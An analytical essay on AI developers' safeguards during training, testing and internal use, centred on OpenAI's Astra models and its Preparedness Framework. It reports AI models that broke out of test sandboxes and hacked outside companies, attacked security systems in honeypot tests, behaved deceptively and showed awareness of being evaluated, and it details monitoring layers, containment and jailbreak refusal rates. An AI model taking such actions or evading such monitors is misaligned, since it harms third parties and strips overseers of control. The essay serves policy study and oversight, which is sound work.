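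Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters (2026) reports that an error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and the model hacked another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said it had changed the company's internal systems. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive and questioned how Meta authorises weaker safeguards for tests.

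A model can also cause trouble when testers deliberately give it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had access to the live internet and took a series of unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's one all involved Irregular's tests, so they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than five independent cases would be. A basic check for internet access might have prevented them. But Anthropic and Irregular overlooked the error for months, and a rule that started at release wouldn't have required them to look for it.

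Outsiders have few other ways to find out about such problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often fix a released model when its faults become public, but internal use gets no such scrutiny. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, would require companies to report certain serious events, but only those that occur outside structured testing. The bill cites the Hugging Face incident, yet because of this exception it might not have forced OpenAI to report it.

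### What an earlier start is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how to compare safeguards that start at release with safeguards that start in training. Suppose a model spends six months in training, testing and internal use, followed by a year on the market. Without safeguards, it poses these risks throughout:

| Route to harm | Chance per month | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per month |
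|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Misuse by an insider | 0.05% | $20 billion | $10 million |
| The model's own actions | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Total | | | $150 million |

After release, misuse by outsiders adds another $1 billion a month, for a total of $1.15 billion. Suppose safeguards prevent 80 per cent of all these losses whenever they are in place, so that 20 per cent remain. The expected loss over the 18 months is then

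Safeguards from release: 6 × $150 million + 12 × 0.2 × $1,150 million = $3.66 billion

Safeguards from training: 6 × 0.2 × $150 million + 12 × 0.2 × $1,150 million = $2.94 billion

Starting the safeguards in training saves $720 million. The earlier start is worthwhile if they cost $60 million a month before release, or $360 million in total. It would still be worthwhile if they prevented only half of pre-release losses, because they break even at 40 per cent.

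Release is much more dangerous than development in this example, but the choice depends only on the losses before release. The model has safeguards after release either way, so the second term is the same in both calculations.

The result depends heavily on the chance of theft, which is very hard to estimate. If that chance were 0.01 per cent a month instead of 0.1 per cent, the expected loss before release would fall from $150 million a month to $60 million. The earlier start would then save $288 million, which is less than it would cost.

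The developer also has less incentive to start early than these figures suggest, because it pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the losses. If it expected to bear a tenth of the losses, starting early would cost it $360 million and save it $72 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore wait until release, even though starting earlier is better for society. This is the main economic reason to require early safeguards rather than leave the timing to the developer.

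*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set a limit on this kind of risk in advance, preferably as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. In the example, the expected damage is $150 million a month without safeguards and $30 million with them. If the limit were $50 million a month, the developer could continue only with safeguards.

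The developer would then turn the limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model reached a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards would have to meet a certain standard, such as a success rate for containment. If the developer couldn't meet that standard, it would have to pause development until it could.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this safety work before the final training run. Even without the finished model, a company can describe how harm could occur, decide how much risk is acceptable and forecast which safeguards it will need. It can then spend the training period measuring the model and looking for dangers it hadn't foreseen. Preparing early is less disruptive, because a company that designs its safeguards only after an alarming test result has to hold back an expensive model while it builds them.

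A developer needs to watch for failures while the model is running, as well as prepare for them beforehand. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the Hugging Face incident, but the models still got out by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about.

### Few users, many copies

An unreleased model has few users and little reach, so outsiders usually can't misuse it unless they steal it. METR acknowledges that testing before release can prevent many such harms, and that it would be a sensible basis for safety if most of the danger came from malicious customers or widespread adoption.

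Having few users also reduces the risk from insiders. Suppose each employee with unrestricted access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing the model each year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 2 per cent if 2,000 employees have access, and about 0.02 per cent if 20 do. But the company has to enforce that limit, so the objection applies to insiders only if the company already has a safeguard before release.

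Secrecy may also give some protection against theft, as METR concedes, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. It probably helps less at a company that everyone expects to be training a more powerful model.

The objection is weakest for the model's own actions, because the number of copies matters more than the number of users. The ExploitGym test had no outside users, but about 1,200 agents used the message board. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside system, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would be

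1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

Anthropic's first review found a much lower rate, with break-ins in about 1 of every 23,500 runs, but the company ran so many tests that its models still got into three organisations.

Even a model that only a few staff use may be able to reach beyond the developer's own code and infrastructure to other companies' systems if its isolation fails.

The best evidence for the objection is that these incidents did relatively little damage. None came close to what OpenAI counts as severe harm, and none involved a thief or a malicious employee. They show that an unreleased model can attack outsiders, but not that such an attack would be catastrophic.

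However, the damage done by earlier models may be a poor guide to what later ones could do. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

The objection is therefore strongest for a model that is poor at hacking, has no access to software tools and answers questions from a few trusted researchers. Until release, such a model might need little more than protection for its weights. A model like Astra, which runs as hundreds of agents with software tools, still poses other risks when there are no customers to misuse it.

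## What do the safeguards consist of, and what do they cost?

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards at each stage describes four kinds of protection: alignment (training a model to behave as intended), isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one fails, another may still prevent the harm or at least alert somebody.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
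|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters, monitoring and investigation of suspicious accounts |

OpenAI reviews the safety of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 on the November account.

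### Training and testing

A developer can't yet rely on a model to behave well during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Research can also involve larger set-ups than customers use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

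OpenAI therefore isolates the model in three layers. The model's code runs in a sandbox, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates that code from the real computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service doesn't by itself open a way out. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account keeps even when it isn't using them. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly attack these boundaries to find weaknesses.

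OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the model weights that it saves during training. A thief who copied one would need the key to run the model. Encryption protects the weights less while the model is running, because the computers usually have to decrypt them first.

Monitoring is meant to catch what isolation misses. It begins with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes three further automated layers (an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation) before people respond. These later layers use more computing power, so they run only on activity that has already raised concern. They check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

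OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In June, staff had investigated an alert about the ExploitGym test and let the run continue.

OpenAI built a central system to stop models faster. It tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system operates on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If the system fails, the models stop too.

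An incident on 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, suggests that deciding to stop a job may take much longer than stopping it. An agent in a training exercise reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If most of that time was spent working out what had happened, a faster switch would have made little difference. OpenAI's current rule should help more, because it stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

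### Use by staff

Internal deployment takes the model out of isolation. Employees may use it in their version of ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk because a mistake or a hostile action could now affect the systems the company uses to build and run its models.

Astra therefore had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Some of OpenAI's tests at this stage check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex to see how the new model would have behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of test is good because it uses ordinary work. But the flags are a monitor's judgements, so fewer flags could mean that Astra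 behaved better or that its misbehaviour was harder for the monitor to recognise.

Other safeguards continue after the model passes. The same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons apply to staff and the public. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, the automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to the user. Monitoring covers everything the model does, especially sending company data where it shouldn't go.

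OpenAI also tested what Astra does when Auto-Review refuses an action. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer way, and failed if it tried a similar command or exploited a weakness in the reviewer's settings. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in these tests.

In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added honeypots (tempting targets that testers plant and watch) to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be unsolvable. The test measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it wasn't simply giving up.

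These percentages come from a simulation designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models were instructed to develop exploits, and the safeguards recorded what happened without blocking it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 56 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often it attacks systems when customers use it. The test does isolate the effect of the model's own training, since nothing else restrained it.

Astra's zero is harder to interpret. A model that never misbehaves in 300 independent tests could still misbehave about 1 per cent of the time, because a model with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). Among 1,200 agents, the number on the message board in July, a 1 per cent rate would mean about 12 attacks. OpenAI also concentrated on respect for security restrictions when it trained Astra, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought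 of. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can establish. The zero is not a guarantee, but a fall from 56 per cent is too large to dismiss.

### Release

Releasing a model gives access to people who want to use it for harm. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* divides the usual defences into changes to the model, controls on its use, and tests that inform the decision to release it. OpenAI uses all three for Astra.

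The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so the share that got through fell by nearly four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. These figures apply to OpenAI's test requests, and real attackers may do better or worse.

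An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why refusals need to be backed by safeguards that track earlier attempts. OpenAI runs filters alongside the model and has improved how well they use context from other conversations. If OpenAI judges an account to be high-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from it. Human and AI investigators at OpenAI also check for misuse afterwards, and they can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter applied to a single request can't do. Vetted defenders can apply for fuller access.

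The last safeguard is to monitor the model itself rather than the customer. When Astra uses tools for outside users, OpenAI monitors all of its activity, much as it does internally, and automatically stops actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It regards alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional one, and hopes that future models will behave well enough never to trigger the monitors.

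### What the safeguards cost

The most visible drawback has been delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

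Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. In mid-August, much of the work involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which was sensible because that research might make such pauses unnecessary. It described the overall effect on frontier research as "great cost and delays".

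OpenAI began a second pause after the September incident. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated and added new blocks in two independent layers. The two pauses took up about 25 days of the ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. OpenAI lost less than 25 days of research, because neither pause stopped all its work. For example, a two-week pause that idled 30 per cent of a company's research computers would waste the equivalent of about four days of their total capacity.

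Monitoring continually uses compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of it because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from the results. With a fixed supply of chips, a 20 per cent overhead means the company can run the model about 17 per cent less (1 − 1/1.2).

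The 20 per cent overhead applies to monitored inference, so its effect on a whole project depends on how much of the project's computing is monitored inference. If half is, monitoring adds 10 per cent to the total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes the figure simply as compute overhead, which could give the impression that monitoring takes a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. After release, the compute needed for monitoring grows with how much customers use the model.

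OpenAI warned before launch that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security work, long-running tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When a customer's own software uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task just stops, which is a bigger problem for a company that left an agent running overnight.

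If real misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly stop legitimate tasks. Suppose customers run 10 million tasks and the model does something unauthorised in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90 of those and wrongly stops one in every thousand other tasks will stop about 10,090 in total, and fewer than 1 per cent of the stops will be justified. OpenAI could reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real cases. A Critical model justifies more interruptions than a weaker one because a missed case could do more damage.

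### Safety cases for training

A list of safeguards doesn't establish that a model is safe to train. To establish safety, other dangerous industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It stresses that a safety case should begin when development begins and stay up to date until the system is retired.

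The argument matters as much as the evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a training run is safe because the model has a 5 per cent chance of trying to attack an outside system, a 2 per cent chance of getting out if it tries, and a 10 per cent chance of escaping the monitors if it gets out. Multiplying these gives

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. But a model skilled enough to break through the isolation may also be better than average at avoiding the monitors. If its chance of doing so were 50 per cent rather than 10, the risk would be five times higher. All the test results could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, so a safety case has to explain why the developer can combine them in this way.

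On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

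The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, developers would look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They would keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. If staff didn't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, so that they can undo the effects.

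A colleague who did not help write the safety case would look for flaws in it and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

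The individual veto is a strong feature. If three reviewers each had an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one noticed it, but only a 35 per cent chance that a majority did. But senior managers at the same company aren't fully independent, because they see much the same evidence and all want the next model. OpenAI's proposal would give the board's safety committee access to the case and give auditors enough access to check it.

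OpenAI's proposal addresses a common weakness in AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers and researchers usually write them to justify releasing a finished model, by arguing that tests found nothing badly wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, and not merely because test flights didn't crash. OpenAI would require the safety argument before training continues, and its layers of isolation are a design decision of this kind, though the honeypot result is closer to evidence from a test flight.

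The proposal still starts late by the standards of other industries. It applies to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, but OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data. A full safety case would include the choices made about pretraining data and the reasons for them.

The November account falls further short of a safety case, because it explains OpenAI's safeguards in general. A safety case would have to identify the ways a particular model could cause harm, specify how much risk is acceptable and argue that the remaining risk is below that level. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence isn't good enough, but it largely decides for itself what is good enough. There is little outside guidance on this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*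 (2026) that risks now emerge during development, but it is still working out best practice with developers and isn't trying to impose requirements.

Even a complete safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to approve a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt's related objection that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The dissent report is a reasonable answer to this, provided that its author can delay a run without being penalized. OpenAI said in September that it was already putting the guidelines into practice, so the first run that a reviewer vetoes will be better evidence of the guidelines' value than the documents are.

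## Did OpenAI follow its own rule with Astra?

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and had not worked out how to handle one. The framework has a halt clause beside each Critical threshold. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". In section 4.4, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching" the Critical level.

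The second statement is only an expectation, but the halt clause is an instruction, even though it appears in a column headed "guidelines". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing the new version, described High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments", so it is fair to treat the halt clause as a commitment.

OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards to end a halt. A separate rule requires it to have working safeguards while it develops a Critical model. The halt clause doesn't define "development" and, unlike the 2023 beta, makes no exception for research that would make the model safer.

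### From suspicion to release

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Promised to revise the framework, with its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
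| 1 September | Placed Astra in the Critical tier and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal finding. OpenAI said the large run was for future versions of Astra, so the company resumed work on a successor four days before it formally classified Astra.

The slowdown had begun before 7 August. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios nevertheless described Astra's slower development as required by the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing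 development once a model reached the threshold.

It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in its 1 September post that the two-week training pause followed that incident and was meant to harden its training systems. OpenAI had just discovered its models inside another company's servers, and might have paused without any written rule.

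### Where is the Critical standard?

The appendix to version 2 of the framework gives examples of safeguards for the High tier and lists required security practices, such as strict limits on staff access and round-the-clock monitoring. It has no equivalent for Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The company had nearly 16 months to do so before it announced its suspicions about Astra. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, though it didn't have to lead to any changes.

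OpenAI could also have specified safeguards for Critical models in the companion framework it published in May 2026, but the section on safety mitigations lists no separate measures for Tier 3, the counterpart of Critical. OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", but that standard leaves open which safeguards a Critical model needs.

The closest thing to a published standard appears under "Safeguards required for critical capabilities" in the 1 September post. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain dangerous actions the model takes by itself.

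These goals don't determine whether a particular set of safeguards is good enough. Under Version 2, OpenAI is supposed to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level of performance the safeguard must reach. For example, it might require monitors to catch 99 per cent of expert testers' attempts to get a model out of its sandbox.

OpenAI's post of 18 August was more concrete about development, with response times for alerts and rules about which work needs monitoring. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said, "We have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also says it restarted the large run only after new requirements were in place. It therefore probably had an internal standard for training Critical models by 28 August, but it doesn't appear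 to have published that standard in a form outsiders could use to check its decisions.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised framework by early December. On 1 September, it was still linking to the April 2025 version. Its *Safety* news page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November, including new rules for how its models should behave and the announcement of Control Room, but no new framework. The November account of safeguards at each stage covers some of what OpenAI had planned for the revision, but it explains the company's practices and isn't a new version of the policy.

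Constantin reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. But OpenAI substantially rewrote the framework in April 2025, so the problem is more recent than the 2023 date suggests.

### Did the pauses amount to a halt?

OpenAI clearly did not meet the expectation it set in section 4.4. By 1 September at the latest, it knew it had a Critical model, but it had only announced that it intended to update the framework. Calling this a broken promise would be too strong, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation. But the statement gave readers reason to think OpenAI would fill a known gap before the gap mattered.

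The halt clause is harder to judge. Read literally, it required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. But OpenAI paused only some of the work on 7 August, and some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements by 18 August. OpenAI says it defined the stronger security requirements over the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. If it was still writing the standard on 7 August, any development of Astra that continued before the standard was finished broke the literal rule.

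There is a good case that OpenAI nevertheless fulfilled the clause's purpose. The clause doesn't require the company to publish its standard, and once a standard exists, work that meets it can continue. Stopping everything would also have stopped research into making Astra safer. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that non-compliant work stayed paused until it complied. This selective approach is consistent with Version 2, which also says the Safety Advisory Group will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

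The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI wrote the requirements when it already had the model and was preparing to release it. In August 2026, it could choose requirements that it knew it could meet within weeks, which it could not have done in 2025. There is no evidence that it deliberately set an easy standard, and the one it chose was demanding enough to delay a good deal of research. But without a published standard, outsiders have to rely on what the company says.

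OpenAI could also argue that the halt clause didn't apply until 1 September, when it formally found that Astra was Critical. The text gives this some support, because the clause is attached to the threshold itself. Section 4.4 also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it requires extra safeguards for them rather than a halt. On this reading, the halt might have lasted no time, because OpenAI had its new requirements in place before it made the finding.

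A rule that works this way would be very weak, because the developer chooses when to make the finding. The developer could wait until its safeguards were ready and never have to stop. It might also fail to notice that a finding was needed. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

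OpenAI's practice also counts against waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI says in the companion framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, which is almost exactly how it described Astra on 7 August. It also presented the August measures as an application of the framework.

OpenAI most likely did not meet section 4.4 but largely served the purpose of the halt clause, at least for its riskiest work. Whether it also followed the clause's wording depends on when it finished its internal standard and what it did with Astra before then, neither of which it has published.

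### Who decides what is sufficient?

Even if the Critical standard were clear, somebody would have to decide whether a model's safeguards met it. For a release, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions. Version 2 has no equivalent procedure for restarting development after a halt. The chief executive or a designee would presumably decide, as with releases, and can accept whatever risk remains.

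OpenAI didn't mention the advisory group, the chief executive or the board's Safety and Security Committee in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcements who approved the restart on 28 August or whether anyone objected.

The advisory group has little power to delay a decision that leadership wants, since leadership can act without it. Members serve one-year terms and leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who often opposed releases could lose the seat without being dismissed. The board could reverse a decision to restart training only if it learned about the decision in time.

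*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advises readers to "model OpenAI as doing whatever leadership wants", and expresses doubt that the advisory group or the board would object successfully. The events of August are weak evidence either way, because if OpenAI's leaders wanted to slow down, the pauses would have looked the same from outside whether or not the advisory group had any influence.

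Leadership also has a lot of freedom to interpret "sufficiently minimize", the phrase OpenAI used on 1 September to justify Astra's release. Suppose a cyberattack would cause $300 billion of damage. One chief executive might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of it each year, an expected annual loss of $30 million, while another might accept a 1 in 100 chance, an expected annual loss of $3 billion. Both could say they had sufficiently minimized the risk. The same critique objects that the phrase would be an adequate standard for any level of danger, so it doesn't help distinguish one level from another.

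Version 2 is more specific about when OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits that it is doing so, and remains more protective than the competitor. Outsiders can at least check whether it has made that admission. OpenAI's August and September announcements about Astra didn't claim this exception, so OpenAI can't use competitors' behaviour to excuse any shortfall in its safeguards.

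OpenAI should hold the evidence needed to judge its August decisions, because Version 2 commits it to recording the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. In November, the company began a pilot in which four outside organisations evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and its protocols cover on-site work, discussions with employees and publication. No public document can currently establish whether a Critical standard existed before the work continued, but assessors with access to the August records could.

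### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, about a week before the warning about Astra. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, senior staff in existing teams took over this work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

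OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which had repeated the story, added OpenAI's response and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

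Despite the denial, both accounts describe specialists responsible for separate subjects. They disagree mainly about whether those specialists still form a team. The original article's objection was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's answer partly addresses this, because one executive oversees all three areas, but having a shared manager does not mean that the specialists work on the risks together.

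The distinction matters for a model like Astra because its risks interact. Its cyber ability makes it more dangerous if it is misaligned, and its ability to hide its reasoning makes the cyber tests harder to interpret. Specialists could each judge their own area correctly and still miss a danger that comes from the combination. There is no evidence that this happened with Astra. OpenAI reached its cyber finding after the reported change, so the new arrangement at least did not prevent an unwelcome finding.

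### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's next decision was stricter. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

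Version 2 probably didn't require this. It requires OpenAI to address each plausible route to severe harm from a misaligned model with "one or more" of several arguments. OpenAI can argue that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors will catch misbehavior, or that the model lacks the access needed to cause harm. OpenAI could have tried to justify releasing a somewhat deceptive model with stronger monitoring and tighter permissions. It chose not to, which suggests that its internal standards for alignment were stricter than its published framework.

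This is better evidence of restraint than the decision to release the original Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned product when it apparently had another option. It did so during its second training pause, when the July incident and a new one in September had made the dangers of a disobedient model unusually obvious. It also kept releasing other models with the 6.1 label, including GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

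GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the gap in OpenAI's most capable line was short. A company that shelves a model when it expects a replacement within a month or two loses perhaps a month or two of sales and suffers some embarrassment. Shelving a model with no replacement coming for a year would be much more expensive, and would be much stronger evidence of the company's willingness to follow its standards.

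Before the later release, OpenAI may have fixed the problem, trained a model that never had it, or lowered its standards. To tell whether it lowered them, an outsider would need both models' results on the same alignment tests and the passing scores OpenAI set before running them. A developer could publish these without helping attackers, since the tests cover honesty and obedience rather than exploits.

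OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that internal rules can influence a company's actions when its leaders take them seriously. But neither rule is known to have stopped leaders from doing something they still wanted to do, which would be a much harder test. OpenAI could rewrite the rules, interpret them and decide when they applied, so it isn't clear what would have happened if its leaders had disagreed with them.

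OpenAI has since proposed rules that would apply to other companies too. In September, OpenAI's *AI policy window* supported international work on "determining when and how development should slow or stop". A later post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for a series of shared capability thresholds, with developers having to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it. Unless the companies settle both before a model reaches that threshold, they will have to write the standard for a model they have already built, as OpenAI did in August.

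## What speaks against holding such models back?

OpenAI now proposes that the whole industry slow down at a capability threshold, which would also affect people outside the industry. A model that can break into a web browser could also help the browser's maintainers find flaws before criminals do. Many objections to strict containment start from the fact that the same capability can be used for both attack and defense.

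Most arguments against holding such models back are arguments against delaying release. A developer can isolate and monitor a model throughout its training and still release it as soon as it is ready, so a good reason to release early isn't necessarily a reason to relax safeguards during development.

### The defenders' case

OpenAI itself makes this argument. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which OpenAI published three days after its first warning about Astra, predicted that attackers would increasingly use AI at unprecedented speed and scale. OpenAI's response was to give trusted defenders its best models before that happens.

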